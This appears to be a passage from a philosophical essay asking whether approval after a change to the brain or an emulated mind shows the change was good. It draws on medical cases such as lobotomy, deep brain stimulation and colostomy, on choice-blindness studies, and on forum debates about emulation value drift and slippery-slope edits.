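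Cowart survived, lost his sight, became a lawyer and campaigned for patients' rights. As he understood it, the doctors had expected him to change his mind about living if they forced him through the treatment. He did change his mind, and said he was glad to be alive, but he also said the doctors should have respected his refusals and let him die.

Cowart's case is awkward for anyone who treats later gladness as permission, because they have to accept his statement that he is glad while rejecting his statement that the doctors had no right to treat him. One could consistently argue that Cowart was an authority on how his life was going but was mistaken about what doctors may do to a patient who refuses. But then something other than his later agreement has to justify the treatment, since he never agreed to it, even afterwards.

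His gladness is better evidence that the treatment benefited him than Ana's gladness is that Edit B benefited her, because the doctors were treating burns and nobody adjusted how much he minded pain or blindness. Still, someone can be glad to be alive now and think that no later happiness was worth the months of agony that came first. Patients who died during similar treatment can't say what they thought of it. And one man's opinion doesn't show that most burn patients would share it, though it does show that a person can hold both parts of it clearly and consistently.

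If researchers had asked Cowart only whether he was glad, they would have counted his treatment as a success. To find out what Ana thinks of Edit B, the engineers should ask her both whether she is glad of it and whether she thinks they were entitled to make it.

### Deferred consent in emergency research

Doctors testing a treatment for cardiac arrest have a few minutes to enrol an unconscious patient. Many countries allow them to enrol her and ask for consent later, a practice called deferred consent. Researchers approach her when she is well enough to decide, or a relative if she isn't.

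By the time researchers can ask a patient who was enrolled in a trial without her consent, she can no longer decide whether to enter it. The European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials requires them to seek her consent to continue taking part. If she refuses, they must tell her that she can object to their using the data they have already collected.

Critics say that deferred consent, despite its name, permits only continued participation. If the trial drug was a single injection, there may be nothing to continue apart from follow-up visits and the use of the patient's records. Leaving the study doesn't undo the injection. Some researchers prefer to call the practice "research without prior consent", which is more accurate.

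The emergency, the chance of benefit and the limits on risk are a more plausible justification for enrolling these patients than their later consent. Asking survivors seems instead to give them back control over whatever is still undecided. A defender of subsequent consent could reply that a patient who says she doesn't mind has also given up any complaint about the injection. She may have, but justifying the trial that way faces Van De Veer's objection about luck, because some patients die before anyone can ask them.

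The European regulation also forbids doctors to enrol a patient this way if they know that she has previously objected to taking part, even if she is dying and there is no time to talk. They may not go ahead in the hope that she will agree later. The engineers who made Edit B did not even face an emergency. They can still ask the edited Ana whether they may go on studying her, but if she says yes, she will have agreed only to the further study.

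## What people say after a change to the brain or body

A psychiatric drug can restore a patient's judgement by ending a delusion, but a lobotomy could impair it. American doctors performed lobotomies on mentally ill patients from the late 1930s until the late 1950s, cutting nerve fibres in the prefrontal lobes, which people use to judge how their lives are going. Many patients and relatives still wrote grateful letters to Walter Freeman, the physician best known for promoting the operation. *Interpreting lobotomy* (Raz, 2014) examines the letters Freeman exchanged with them over several decades.

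One patient told Freeman that she had calmed down and did her own housework, apart from the general cleaning on Fridays. A daughter wrote that her mother had become "a pretty reliable dishwasher". Freeman recorded each patient's paid work and housework on a chart. He and the families tended to count an operation as a success if the patient could do something useful afterwards, even when she did far less than before her illness.

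Other letters describe terrible results. The father of a patient whom Raz calls Bert Langer reported that his son was living in an institution and had seizures, a complication of the surgery. During one seizure the son fell on a heating pipe and burned himself severely, and a skin graft failed. The father was still thankful, because his son had "no emotional reaction whatsoever" and so no longer suffered mental torment. Another patient died after a second operation. Her sister thanked Freeman and his partner, James Watts, for their concern, and was sure the patient would have thanked them too.

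If Bert Langer's father was right, Bert had lost far more than Ana loses through Edit B, and nothing could upset him any longer, including that loss. Relief from torment may have benefited him, but his lack of complaint is no evidence that he lost little.

Nobody had operated on the relatives, so their gratitude needs a different explanation. Raz points to their relationship with Freeman, who sent his former patients letters and cards for decades. Families saw his willingness to attempt a risky operation as dedication, and felt that even a failed operation had contributed to medical progress. So a witness with an unaltered brain can also approve for reasons that have little to do with how the patient is doing. If Ana's employer praised Edit B because she now finished more work, his praise would be about as informative as the daughter's remark about the dishes.

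The letters can't show what share of patients approved, since grateful families were probably more likely to keep writing. In *The Lobotomy Letters*, a book based on this correspondence, Raz describes many reports of improvement, but lobotomy did not reliably make people content. A young woman Raz calls Wilma Rogers had two operations in 1954 and then pleaded with Freeman for a third, in an articulate letter about her paralysing anxiety. She killed herself in 1956, aged 26. She wanted another lobotomy because the first two hadn't helped, but someone who knew only about her request might have concluded that they had. So when Ana says she would choose her edit again, the engineers should ask her why.

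### A choice made with the stimulation off

Deep brain stimulation changes how the brain works, and doctors can adjust the effect. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device under the skin sends electrical pulses through them. The treatment can greatly improve movement in people with Parkinson's disease. But by one estimate, about one in ten patients who receive it in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, develop unwanted changes in mood or behaviour.

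In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens and colleagues describe a man of 62 who became manic three years after his surgery. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions about his treatment. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. In the end, no setting gave him both adequate movement and sound judgement. Leentjens (2017) explains that the range of settings between too little movement and too little judgement had shrunk as the disease progressed.

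The patient could live in a nursing home, clear-headed and bedridden, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose the psychiatric ward, and they arranged for his legal commitment there.

A person can therefore have a good reason to accept a change that will damage his judgement. The man could want to get out of bed even when he wasn't manic, so his reason for accepting the mania didn't have to depend on his manic judgement. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might also have felt more like himself when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this reading speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said.

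Unlike the engineers who made Edit B, his doctors had permission from a competent person who understood what he would lose. If he had chosen the nursing home and they had turned up the stimulation anyway, he might have been delighted with life on the ward. But mania can make people pleased with almost anything, so his approval would have been little better evidence than Ana's after Edit C.

One man's choice doesn't show what other patients would want, or that he was right about which life would be better for him. He may have remembered the mania as more pleasant or less destructive than it was.

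### Patients and spouses who disagree

A psychiatrist in Brisbane and a colleague studied what happens when a patient and his family see the same change differently. They interviewed ten Parkinson's patients and, separately, their spouses. They chose these patients from a group of 91 because brain stimulation seemed to have caused psychiatric symptoms in them, and held the interviews after those symptoms had gone.

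One patient, a retired government administrator, became crude and irritable after surgery, took up sports betting and bought a sports car in an online auction. He told the interviewer that his urges came from boredom and his own free will, and that his brain was simply more active. He wanted it to stay that way and warned that anyone who tried to make it less active would regret it. His wife thought he had returned to an exaggerated version of the personality he had in his early twenties.

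Another patient's wife said that he disliked having his stimulation reduced because he had grown used to the energy it gave him. She compared this to an addiction. After an earlier increase in stimulation, he had started drinking heavily, assaulted her and tried to kill himself.

A third patient, a retired teacher, had angry outbursts at her husband, who also reported that she spent compulsively. She said she had always been outspoken and felt that her personality was coming back. Her doctors eventually had to reposition an electrode surgically. Her husband said that a video of her behaviour would have surprised her, and that she still believed she had been fine. By then her symptoms had gone, so the setting that caused them can't fully explain why she still defended her behaviour. She may never have noticed how she was behaving, and so had no memory of it that would make her doubt she had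 been fine.

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* recommends asking relatives, because patients may be unaware of subtle or temporary changes. But relatives have interests of their own. One woman in Brisbane said she and her husband had always been a team, until he began calling her controlling and didn't want her to look after him. The stimulation may have made him unfair to her, or he may have been objecting to something that had bothered him for years.

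Ana's sister would be in a similar position after Edit B. She could reliably report how many calls Ana had missed and whether Ana sounded distracted during the others. She would be a less reliable judge of whether the change was bad for Ana, because she would want the old Ana back whether or not it was.

Patients and spouses in Brisbane often blamed the device for bad behaviour but attributed good changes, such as energy and generosity, to the patient's real self. They were also more likely to see a change as inauthentic if it came soon after an adjustment to the stimulation. If people generally judge this way, Ana would find it easier to accept the weakening of her attachment as her own if it happened slowly, even if the engineers had caused it just as directly.

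The patients and their spouses said they would still choose the surgery again, mainly because the patients could move better and needed less medication. They approved of the treatment as a whole, which didn't mean they approved of the gambling or the rages. Ana's approval of Edit B is similarly hard to interpret, because she may be thinking mostly of her concentration. The engineers should ask whether she would still want the weaker attachment if she could have the concentration without it.

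The Brisbane interviews can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers chose patients who had developed symptoms. In *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018) followed 64 patients and their caregivers from before surgery and found that stimulation did not alter the burden on caregivers overall. It is also hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease, the medication and the strain of major surgery. Critics have argued that there is little evidence for the claim that stimulation changes personality. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) concluded that these critics had weakened the claim without refuting it. In *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, Lewis, Maier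 and colleagues (2015) had pointed out that patients and caregivers often mention such changes but few researchers had studied them.

Some changes may restore an earlier self. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises an Australian study of eleven patients and their caregivers, in which stimulation helped some patients recover the self they had been before the illness. A patient who has really recovered that self is in much the same position as a psychiatric patient whose delusions have ended. But the retired teacher also believed that her old self was returning, so a patient's belief that his old self has returned isn't enough to show that it has.

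### Current and former colostomy patients

A colostomy changes the body without altering the brain. Surgeons bring part of the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag, and they can sometimes reverse the operation later. People who have never had a serious health condition often expect life with it to be worse than patients say it is. Asking people who used to have the condition might settle which group is right.

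Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public over the internet. They measured how people valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off, which asks how much length of life someone would give up for better health. For example, someone who considers ten years with a colostomy as good as eight years in full health gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8. Former patients gave much lower values than current patients did, and similar values to the public, even though former patients had lived with a colostomy and most of the public presumably had not.

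This complicates Mill's proposal to trust judges who know both conditions. Former patients know both, but so do current patients, who lived without a colostomy before their surgery. The two groups still disagree, and Mill's test doesn't determine which to believe.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have misremembered. They may have relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them instead of recalling what their days had been like. Another explanation is that current patients have adapted. They may have got used to the bag, so that their days really are good, or they may now care less about what the colostomy prevents them from doing. What one patient would say during the colostomy and after its reversal depends on which explanation is right.

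| Explanation | How she remembers her days with the colostomy | How she values life with a colostomy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembering | As worse than she reported at the time | Lower than before |
| She had got used to it | As she reported them at the time | About the same as before |
| Her values changed, then changed back | As she reported them at the time | Lower than before |

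Getting used to a colostomy could explain why current patients value their lives more highly than the public expects. It doesn't explain why former patients rate life with a colostomy so low. The explanation for that must be misremembering, a change in values or some difference between the groups. The groups may well have differed, because someone who expects a reversal has less reason to get used to the bag.

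Smith and colleagues surveyed different people in each group, so their results don't show which of these explanations is right. It would help to ask the same people at both times, as researchers have done for other conditions. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier condition on seven of ten scales as significantly worse than they had reported at the time. On the scale for work and everyday activities, their average was about 72 out of 100 at the time but only 41 when they recalled it later. But their recollection of their overall quality of life did not differ significantly from their original reports.

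Other patients remember more accurately. *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* compared what people having hip or knee replacements reported before surgery with what they later recalled. They remembered their health as slightly worse than they had reported, but the differences were not statistically significant. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with spinal cord injuries expected much more improvement than they got. Their ratings fell very slightly between the last two interviews, but on average they remembered a small improvement, which may have been due to chance. So the colostomy patients may have misremembered, but that may not explain the whole difference.

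People may also use the rating scale differently. *It Must be Awful for Them* reports that raters' own current health affects how they distinguish between health conditions. A former patient may rate a colostomy from the standpoint of someone who is well again, even if she remembers it perfectly. The time trade-off reduces this problem because she answers in years of life instead of on a rating scale, but she still has to decide how much those years are worth to her.

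A colostomy is most like Edit A, since the surgery doesn't change the patient's attachments or her disposition to approve. But if current patients have come to care less about what they lost, their values have shifted somewhat as Ana's do in Edit B, though through living with the condition. The study can't show which group values life with a colostomy correctly. Former patients' low ratings don't justify dismissing what current patients say, just as other people's low opinion of disability doesn't justify dismissing the testimony Barnes defends. Similarly, if Ana recovered her full attachment and then described her edited months as empty, she might be remembering them accurately, or she might be inferring from how much she now loves her sister that they must have been empty.

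### Reasons for answers that people never gave

People can give fluent reasons for opinions they did not hold a few minutes earlier. In experiments on choice blindness, psychologists secretly replace a person's choice or answer with a different one, and the person often fails to notice and goes on to defend the replacement. This is a problem for Harman's recommendation to ask people for their reasons before trusting their testimony about a life-changing experience.

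In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles. The others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two that the slip had reversed.

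Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, including those where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first marked. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed more often, but those who had marked either end of the scale still missed 31 per cent of the reversals. Those who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

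Forgetting does not seem to fully explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered three ratings from each of 88 people, who detected 40.5 per cent of the changes. The researchers concluded that poor memory alone is not enough to produce the effect.

The new preferences can outlast the conversation. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown a stronger preference for the swapped option within seconds. In an experiment on political opinions with two sessions roughly a week apart, the shift was still there at the second session, though such a shift may fade within a year. It was largest among people who could explain the false answers freely. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation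 Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found lasting shifts in two experiments, the first with 140 participants. They attribute these shifts to people's false beliefs about their earlier attitudes and the reasons they made up to support them.

There are also limits to what people will accept. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people in Argentina detected 40 per cent of the altered answers, and 48 of them missed at least one. But nobody who stated a choice of presidential candidate at the start had changed it by the end. Ana's love for her sister is probably more like a settled voting intention than an opinion about email surveillance, so secretly altering her answers to a questionnaire would be unlikely to weaken it.

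Choice blindness is most useful for thinking about Edit B, though it doesn't closely match any of Ana's edits because nobody alters the participants' brains. After Edit B, Ana may explain that she used to depend on her sister too much and is better off with some distance. Her explanation may be correct, but the participants also sounded sensible when they defended positions that an experimenter had given them. So a good explanation from Ana is weak evidence that she reached her new view by reasoning. After Edit A, the engineers could check her explanation against the proofs she had finished. Edit C would affect her more thoroughly than choice blindness affects people, since the participants rejected many of the false answers.

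Unlike the participants, Ana remembers what she said before. She would lose that advantage if the engineers falsely told her she had asked for Edit B, and she might then sincerely explain why she had wanted it. People can also forget their earlier views without anyone deceiving them. Many change their minds over the years about what treatment they would want if they became gravely ill, but when researchers ask, most of them believe they have always wanted what they want now. The engineers should therefore record Ana's refusal and her reasons in her own words, and play the recording to her before they ask what she thinks of the edit.

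## Copies, reversal and series of small edits

A recording can remind Ana what she used to think, but it can't answer questions. If the engineers had saved a copy of her before the edit, they could start the copy, tell her how the edited Ana has been living, and ask what she thinks of it. They could also run both versions at once, or undo the edit and ask again. Doctors can't do most of these things with patients. These checks might help separate approval that reflects a real benefit from approval that the edit manufactured, though each can go wrong.

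### Why an emulation's values might drift

People in online forums have argued for years that nobody could make an emulation much smarter without also changing what it wants. A person couldn't list most of the details of her preferences, and engineers can't deliberately preserve what they can't describe. Accidental changes also don't correct themselves. If an edit accidentally weakened Ana's love for her sister, the edited Ana would have less reason to want it back, and later accidents could weaken it further.

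Others reply that people don't want their preferences frozen. On this view, people want the values they would reach if they were wiser, and making emulations wiser would show what those values are. In a LessWrong thread called *value deathism*, one participant argues, much as Blackford does, that their present values include wanting future events to update those values. Neither this point nor Blackford's supports Edit B, because Ana had already ruled that edit out.

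In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) thinks emulation carries a much higher risk of value drift than other ways of making people much more intelligent, such as gene editing. One reason is that the structures beneath the cortex, which have a lot to do with what people value, are more varied than the cortex and would take much more scientific work to model accurately. Another is that gene editing starts with a normal brain, whereas engineers building an emulation would copy as much of the brain as they could and fill in the remaining details by seeing what worked. If they judged this by how well Ana proved theorems, they could miss an error that affected only how she felt about people.

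Some of the features that make an emulation easy to alter also make it easy to examine. Benson-Tilsen points out that engineers could read everything inside it, repeat its computations exactly, compare different tweaks and split a running mind into two copies.

The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation would typically care at least a little about the person it was copied from, though it would tend to drift away from her state of mind over time. A reader replied that their own values had changed in ten years, so a copy running much faster would soon diverge. The author answered that "we usually endorse the way that our values change over time". The reader attributed about 70 per cent of this endorsement to tautology, because people naturally value whatever they now value, and 20 per cent to a habit of justifying past decisions. They thought only the remaining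 10 per cent was real consistency, meaning that the past self would also have approved if asked.

The author replied that their past self did endorse their present self. The reader doubted it, since a child of four or five would want an adult to spend far more on sweets and toys. The author answered, correctly, that adults' values are much more stable than children's. The reader's percentages are only guesses, but the reader did identify the part of the approval that would be good evidence. Somebody would have to ask the past self to find out how large that part is. The author could only report what their present self believed the past one would say, whereas Ana's engineers could start the saved copy and ask her.

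### Approval at every step

Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die. Someone then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

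Gandhi might sensibly plan to stop after five pills. But when he decides about the sixth, he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill, and he cares a little less about keeping the rest. If at each stage he is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is killing indiscriminately. He consents to every pill beforehand, and after each one he could honestly say that he was glad he took it.

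The same could happen to an emulation that was less strict than Ana. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit in a series slightly improves this emulation's concentration and cuts her concern for her sister by 5 per cent of what is left, and that she accepts any change of less than 10 per cent in that concern, measured from its level at the time. She therefore agrees to every edit in advance. Afterwards she compares her present concern with the previous level, which was about 5.3 per cent higher, and approves because the difference is still under 10 per cent. After *n* edits, 0.95ⁿ of her original concern remains, so after 14 edits she has less than half of it left (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.488).

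| Edits so far | Original concern left | Would the original Ana accept this total change in one step? | Would the latest Ana accept going back in one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 90.25% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 85.7% | No | No |
| 7 | 69.8% | No | No |
| 14 | 48.8% | No | No |

The answers in the second row differ because the same gap is a larger percentage of a smaller amount. A fall from 100 to 90.25 is a cut of 9.75 per cent, but going back up to 100 is a rise of 10.8 per cent.

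From the third edit onwards, the original Ana would have refused the total change, but the engineers never asked her about the total. After the fourteenth edit, she would refuse to have her old concern restored all at once, because that would raise it by about 105 per cent, but she would agree to have it restored in fourteen steps of about 5.3 per cent each. She would approve every step down and every step back up by the same rule, so her approval can't show which end of the series is better.

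Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit while he still has all his reluctance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is important because, after five pills, Gandhi would want to set a new limit at 90 per cent. A similar limit of 10 per cent, measured from Ana's original concern, would stop her series after the second edit.

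A series of changes can also weaken someone's resistance without directly altering her values. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* gives an example from gun laws. When there is no ban, a ban on all handguns may look like a large step compared with a ban on small, cheap ones. Once the smaller ban is law, a ban on all handguns becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, engineers who wanted Ana to accept a seventh edit could make it seem moderate by also offering her a much larger one.

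Gandhi takes the pills for the money. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) instead describes a series in which each version of Armstrong makes the next change because he believes it is right. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals, and the third cares equally about every sentient creature. The fourth can't define sentience clearly, so he extends his concern to all living things. The fifth adds art and beauty, and the sixth values everything. The seventh notices that animals eat one another and damage rocks he values, so he decides to destroy all life to keep the remaining objects safe. Armstrong was criticising a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be.

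Armstrong doesn't consider the seventh version's values any better for having developed from his own. He points out that torture could probably make him accept any values, so a later version's acceptance of something is only weak evidence that it is acceptable.

A commenter, Lukas Gloor, was reminded of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the next step would be rights for women. That man would be wrong to object, even though he predicted the next step correctly. Gloor thinks the first Armstrong should have no vote on the final conclusion until he has gone through all the arguments, since his own values might imply something he finds absurd at first. This is a good reply when each step is an argument, because the first Armstrong could go through them and perhaps find a mistake, such as the jump from valuing beautiful things to valuing every rock, but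 Ana's fourteen edits include no arguments for her to go through.

Yudkowsky joked in the same thread that he would show an AI the series as an example of what to avoid, and the AI would ask him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibited it. In another commenter's continuation of the joke, Yudkowsky admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer, and the AI asks him for a general rule to tell which upgrades are safe. Ana's engineers would have the same problem if they relied on an edited mind to tell them which edits to trust.

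The possible checks are different ways of trying to avoid this problem. Some come from the writers above, and others are inferences from their work and the medical cases.

| Check | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| An unedited copy as judge | Commenters on Armstrong's post proposed it for imagined versions of one person |
| Running copies side by side | Benson-Tilsen lists the technique as an advantage in making a mind smarter; using it to check approval is an inference |
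| Undoing the edit and asking again | An inference from the patient who chose with his brain stimulation off |
| Standards written beforehand | Alexander's limit on pills, and a commenter's cap on the number of steps |
| Leaving the judging faculties unedited | An inference |
| Outside observers | An inference from the practice of asking patients' relatives |

### An unedited copy as judge

One of those commenters, moridinamael, suggested that the first Armstrong should have to approve the second before anyone moved on to the third. Under this proposal, the second could argue for his approval, but nobody should ever delete the first, because he is the only basis for keeping the series coherent.

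Ana's saved copy could serve the same purpose. When Ana refused Edit B, she could only guess how life after it would go. The copy could read a year of the edited Ana's diary, look at the proofs the edited Ana has finished and talk to her. If the copy then said she had been wrong to refuse, her approval would be much better evidence than the edited Ana's, because nothing has weakened the feeling that would make the copy object. The copy could also judge a long series of edits well, because she would compare the latest Ana with herself rather than with the Ana of one edit earlier.

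But the edited mind might win the copy over unfairly. Carinthium, a commenter, proposed letting the first and last versions argue, and accepting the last one's values only if it convinced the first. Viliam_Bur asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing, since the last version might consider it an ethical and efficient way to communicate with lesser minds. Carinthium then excluded any method that either side would regard as brainwashing or unfair manipulation if they knew all the facts. Another commenter, khafra, replied that deciding which facts are morally relevant is a big part of the original problem. Unfair persuasion is probably not a serious worry after a single edit to Ana's concentration, but it could become one after many edits.

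The engineers could also cheat by asking repeatedly. If the copy said no, they could restart her from the same saved state, present the evidence a little differently and ask again, and she would not remember refusing. Suppose her mood and the order of the evidence give each attempt a 5 per cent chance of producing a yes. In fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one yes would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Her approval would be very weak evidence unless somebody outside the project knew how many times they had asked.

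Even a copy that nobody has manipulated has never experienced the better concentration, and she is likely to be biased towards her own values. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect a closely related bias, the preference for things as they are. They describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire. When the experimenters offered a swap, about 90 per cent kept what they had.

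Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is for someone who thinks it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction, for example by raising human intelligence. We ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she says yes, she seems to think the present level happens to be the best one available, and she should explain why. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she simply prefers the status quo.

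The engineers could apply the test to Ana's copy by asking whether she would also refuse an edit that strengthened her attachment to her sister. If she would welcome one, she isn't just defending the level she has. If she would refuse it, she might still have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that changing can be disruptive or risky, and the copy might say that she and her sister have built their lives around a weekly call and that a more devoted Ana would be a nuisance. The engineers should test the edited Ana in the same way. If she wouldn't want her old attachment back or a further reduction, she also needs to explain why her present level is the right one.

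Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for people who object to changes in both directions. Suppose a slow fault in Ana's computer is about to strengthen her attachment until she can think of little except her sister. She agrees to a weakening edit that cancels the fault and keeps her attachment where it was. Later the fault is about to disappear, and unless the engineers remove the edit, her attachment will fall to the level it has after Edit B. If she tells them to leave the edit in place, it is hard to see why she objected to that level before. If she asks them to remove it, her objection to Edit B can't have been only a dislike of letting engineers alter her feelings.

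Ana could pass these tests even if her attachment isn't at the best possible level. If she failed them, the engineers would still need permission to change it, because people can have the right to keep their own character even when they are biased towards it.

### Running copies side by side

Two copies that start from the same saved state have had the same life. If the engineers edit one of them and then play both the same message from Ana's sister, any difference in their first response comes from the edit, as long as everything else in the two runs is identical. If one copy rang back at once and the other put it off until the weekend, the engineers would know that they had made Edit B, even if they had meant to make Edit A and both copies said they were perfectly happy.

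Longer comparisons are harder to interpret because even unedited copies change over time. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that people could copy emulations cheaply and that the copies would then diverge. An unedited copy who made a new friend in March might be missing calls by June. The engineers should therefore run several unedited copies to measure how much they differ. If five of them missed between two and nine calls in a year, eight missed calls by an edited copy would be little evidence about the edit, but twenty-five would be a warning.

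Ana also has only one sister, who would notice if six copies of Ana rang her every Sunday. The engineers might have to use a simulated sister instead, and the copies might behave differently if they realised she wasn't real.

Behaviour can show that an edit weakened an attachment, but not whether the loss was acceptable. Someone has to judge the two lives to decide that, and each copy may prefer her own.

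Copies might also have reasons to say what suits the group. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If Ana's copies became like this, they might all praise an edit that made the group more productive, even if some privately thought it had made them worse off. Approval from ten such copies would be hardly any better evidence than approval from one.

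### Undoing the edit and asking again

The engineers could undo Edit B by loading the state they saved beforehand. But the Ana who woke up would remember nothing of the edited year, so she could tell them no more than the unedited copy could. They would do better to restore only the connections that the edit had weakened and leave her newer memories alone. She could then compare her life with and without the edit, with her full attachment restored.

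The doctors of the man with Parkinson's disease did something similar when they turned his stimulation off and asked him to choose between two lives. Engineers could go further with Ana by asking her the same question in both conditions.

| What she prefers while edited | What she prefers after they undo the edit | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The edit | The edit | The edit was probably good for her |
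| No edit | No edit | The edit was probably bad for her |
| The edit | No edit | Her answer depends on her current values |
| No edit | The edit | She may be unhappy either way, or remember one condition badly |

Howard's two-path test relies on what Ana would say in each of two possible lives. Here, one person has lived in both conditions and can compare them while in either one. After Edit A, she would probably prefer the edit in both conditions, since she would miss her concentration as soon as she lost it. After Edit B, she would most likely prefer whichever condition she was in. The engineers would then know not to rely on her approval, but they still wouldn't know which condition was better for her.

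For Edit C, they could undo one part at a time. If they removed only the disposition to approve and Ana immediately began to complain, they would know that the disposition had been hiding a problem. If she still approved, it might be because the edit had helped her or because her attachment was still weak. They could find out more by restoring the attachment as well.

Her memory is the main weakness of this check. She might remember spending quiet evenings alone during the edited year, but not what she valued about them, because undoing the edit removed that way of valuing them. Like the former colostomy patients, she might then guess that she had been worse off than she was. A diary from that year would show her how often she was content, though it might not help her see why. If the restored Ana prefers the edit despite these memory problems, her approval is strong evidence that the edit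 was acceptable. Her rejection would be weaker evidence against it, because undoing the edit may have made her a poor judge of what she enjoyed while she had it.

The engineers would also need the edited Ana's permission to undo the edit. If she refused, they couldn't avoid the problem by copying her and restoring only the copy, since the copy would have the same objection. Before the first edit, they could ask her to agree to a trial month with a restoration at the end. But she might change her mind by the end of the month, and on Dougherty's view of consent her later refusal would override her earlier agreement.

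### Standards written before the edit

Before an edit, Ana could write down what would count as failure, such as missing more than a quarter of her sister's calls in the first three months, however happy she is about it. She would set this standard while still fully attached to her sister, and the edit couldn't lower it. The engineers would also know exactly what to measure. As with Gandhi's pills, she should give the standard to a friend, since the edited Ana might want to relax it.

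Any standard she could write would miss some losses. She might keep every call but answer her email throughout, or ring on time but stop asking how her sister is. The standard could also count a good change as a failure, for example if her sister later asked for fewer calls because of a new job. Nancy Lebovitz observed in the discussion of Armstrong's post that many of a person's values come from experience, and that there is a limit to how well people can extrapolate from experience they haven't had. She compared this to business plans, which are of limited use because a business discovers new opportunities only by doing the work.

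Somebody has to be able to revise the standards, or a badly written one would bind Ana for ever. But if the edited Ana could revise them alone, they would give her earlier self little protection. Revisions could instead require the agreement of both the edited Ana and the saved copy. If Ana's sister really did ask for fewer calls, both would probably agree to the change, but the copy would be unlikely to accept a change made only because the edited Ana no longer minded missing calls.

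A commenter called nigerweiss proposed a simpler standard, which limits the number of steps between a person's present values and the values the AI acts on to two or three. This would let values change without drifting far enough to become horrifying. Applied to a series of edits, the limit would at least make the engineers stop and review the combined change. But nigerweiss would let the person raise or lower the limit later if their extrapolated values approved, which would leave the decision to a mind the edits had already changed. After three edits, Ana could vote for three more, much as the fifth pill leaves Gandhi wanting another five. Counting steps also treats a tiny edit the same as a drastic one.

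The same comment points out that judging changes by a person's present values would also protect the values of a deeply racist person. Most people would probably accept this, since the alternative is to let engineers decide whose values deserve protection, and anyone can still try to change a racist's mind by argument.

### What to leave unedited, and whom to ask

It would be better not to damage Ana's judgement in the first place. Engineers could list what she would need in order to notice that something had gone wrong, including her attachments, memory and ability to feel regret, and avoid editing any of it. If they succeeded, the edit would be like Edit A, and her approval would be about as reliable as a patient's report on new glasses.

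But nobody knows whether a brain can be divided up like this. The forum writers' argument about preferences suggests that it can't, at least not without a good theory of what preferences are. Even an edit that affected only concentration might change how Ana judges the edit. Some of her thoughts about her sister may come when her attention wanders. If it wandered less often, she would love her sister as much as ever but think of her less, and might not notice. The engineers would have to ask how often Ana thinks about her sister, as well as how much she cares about her.

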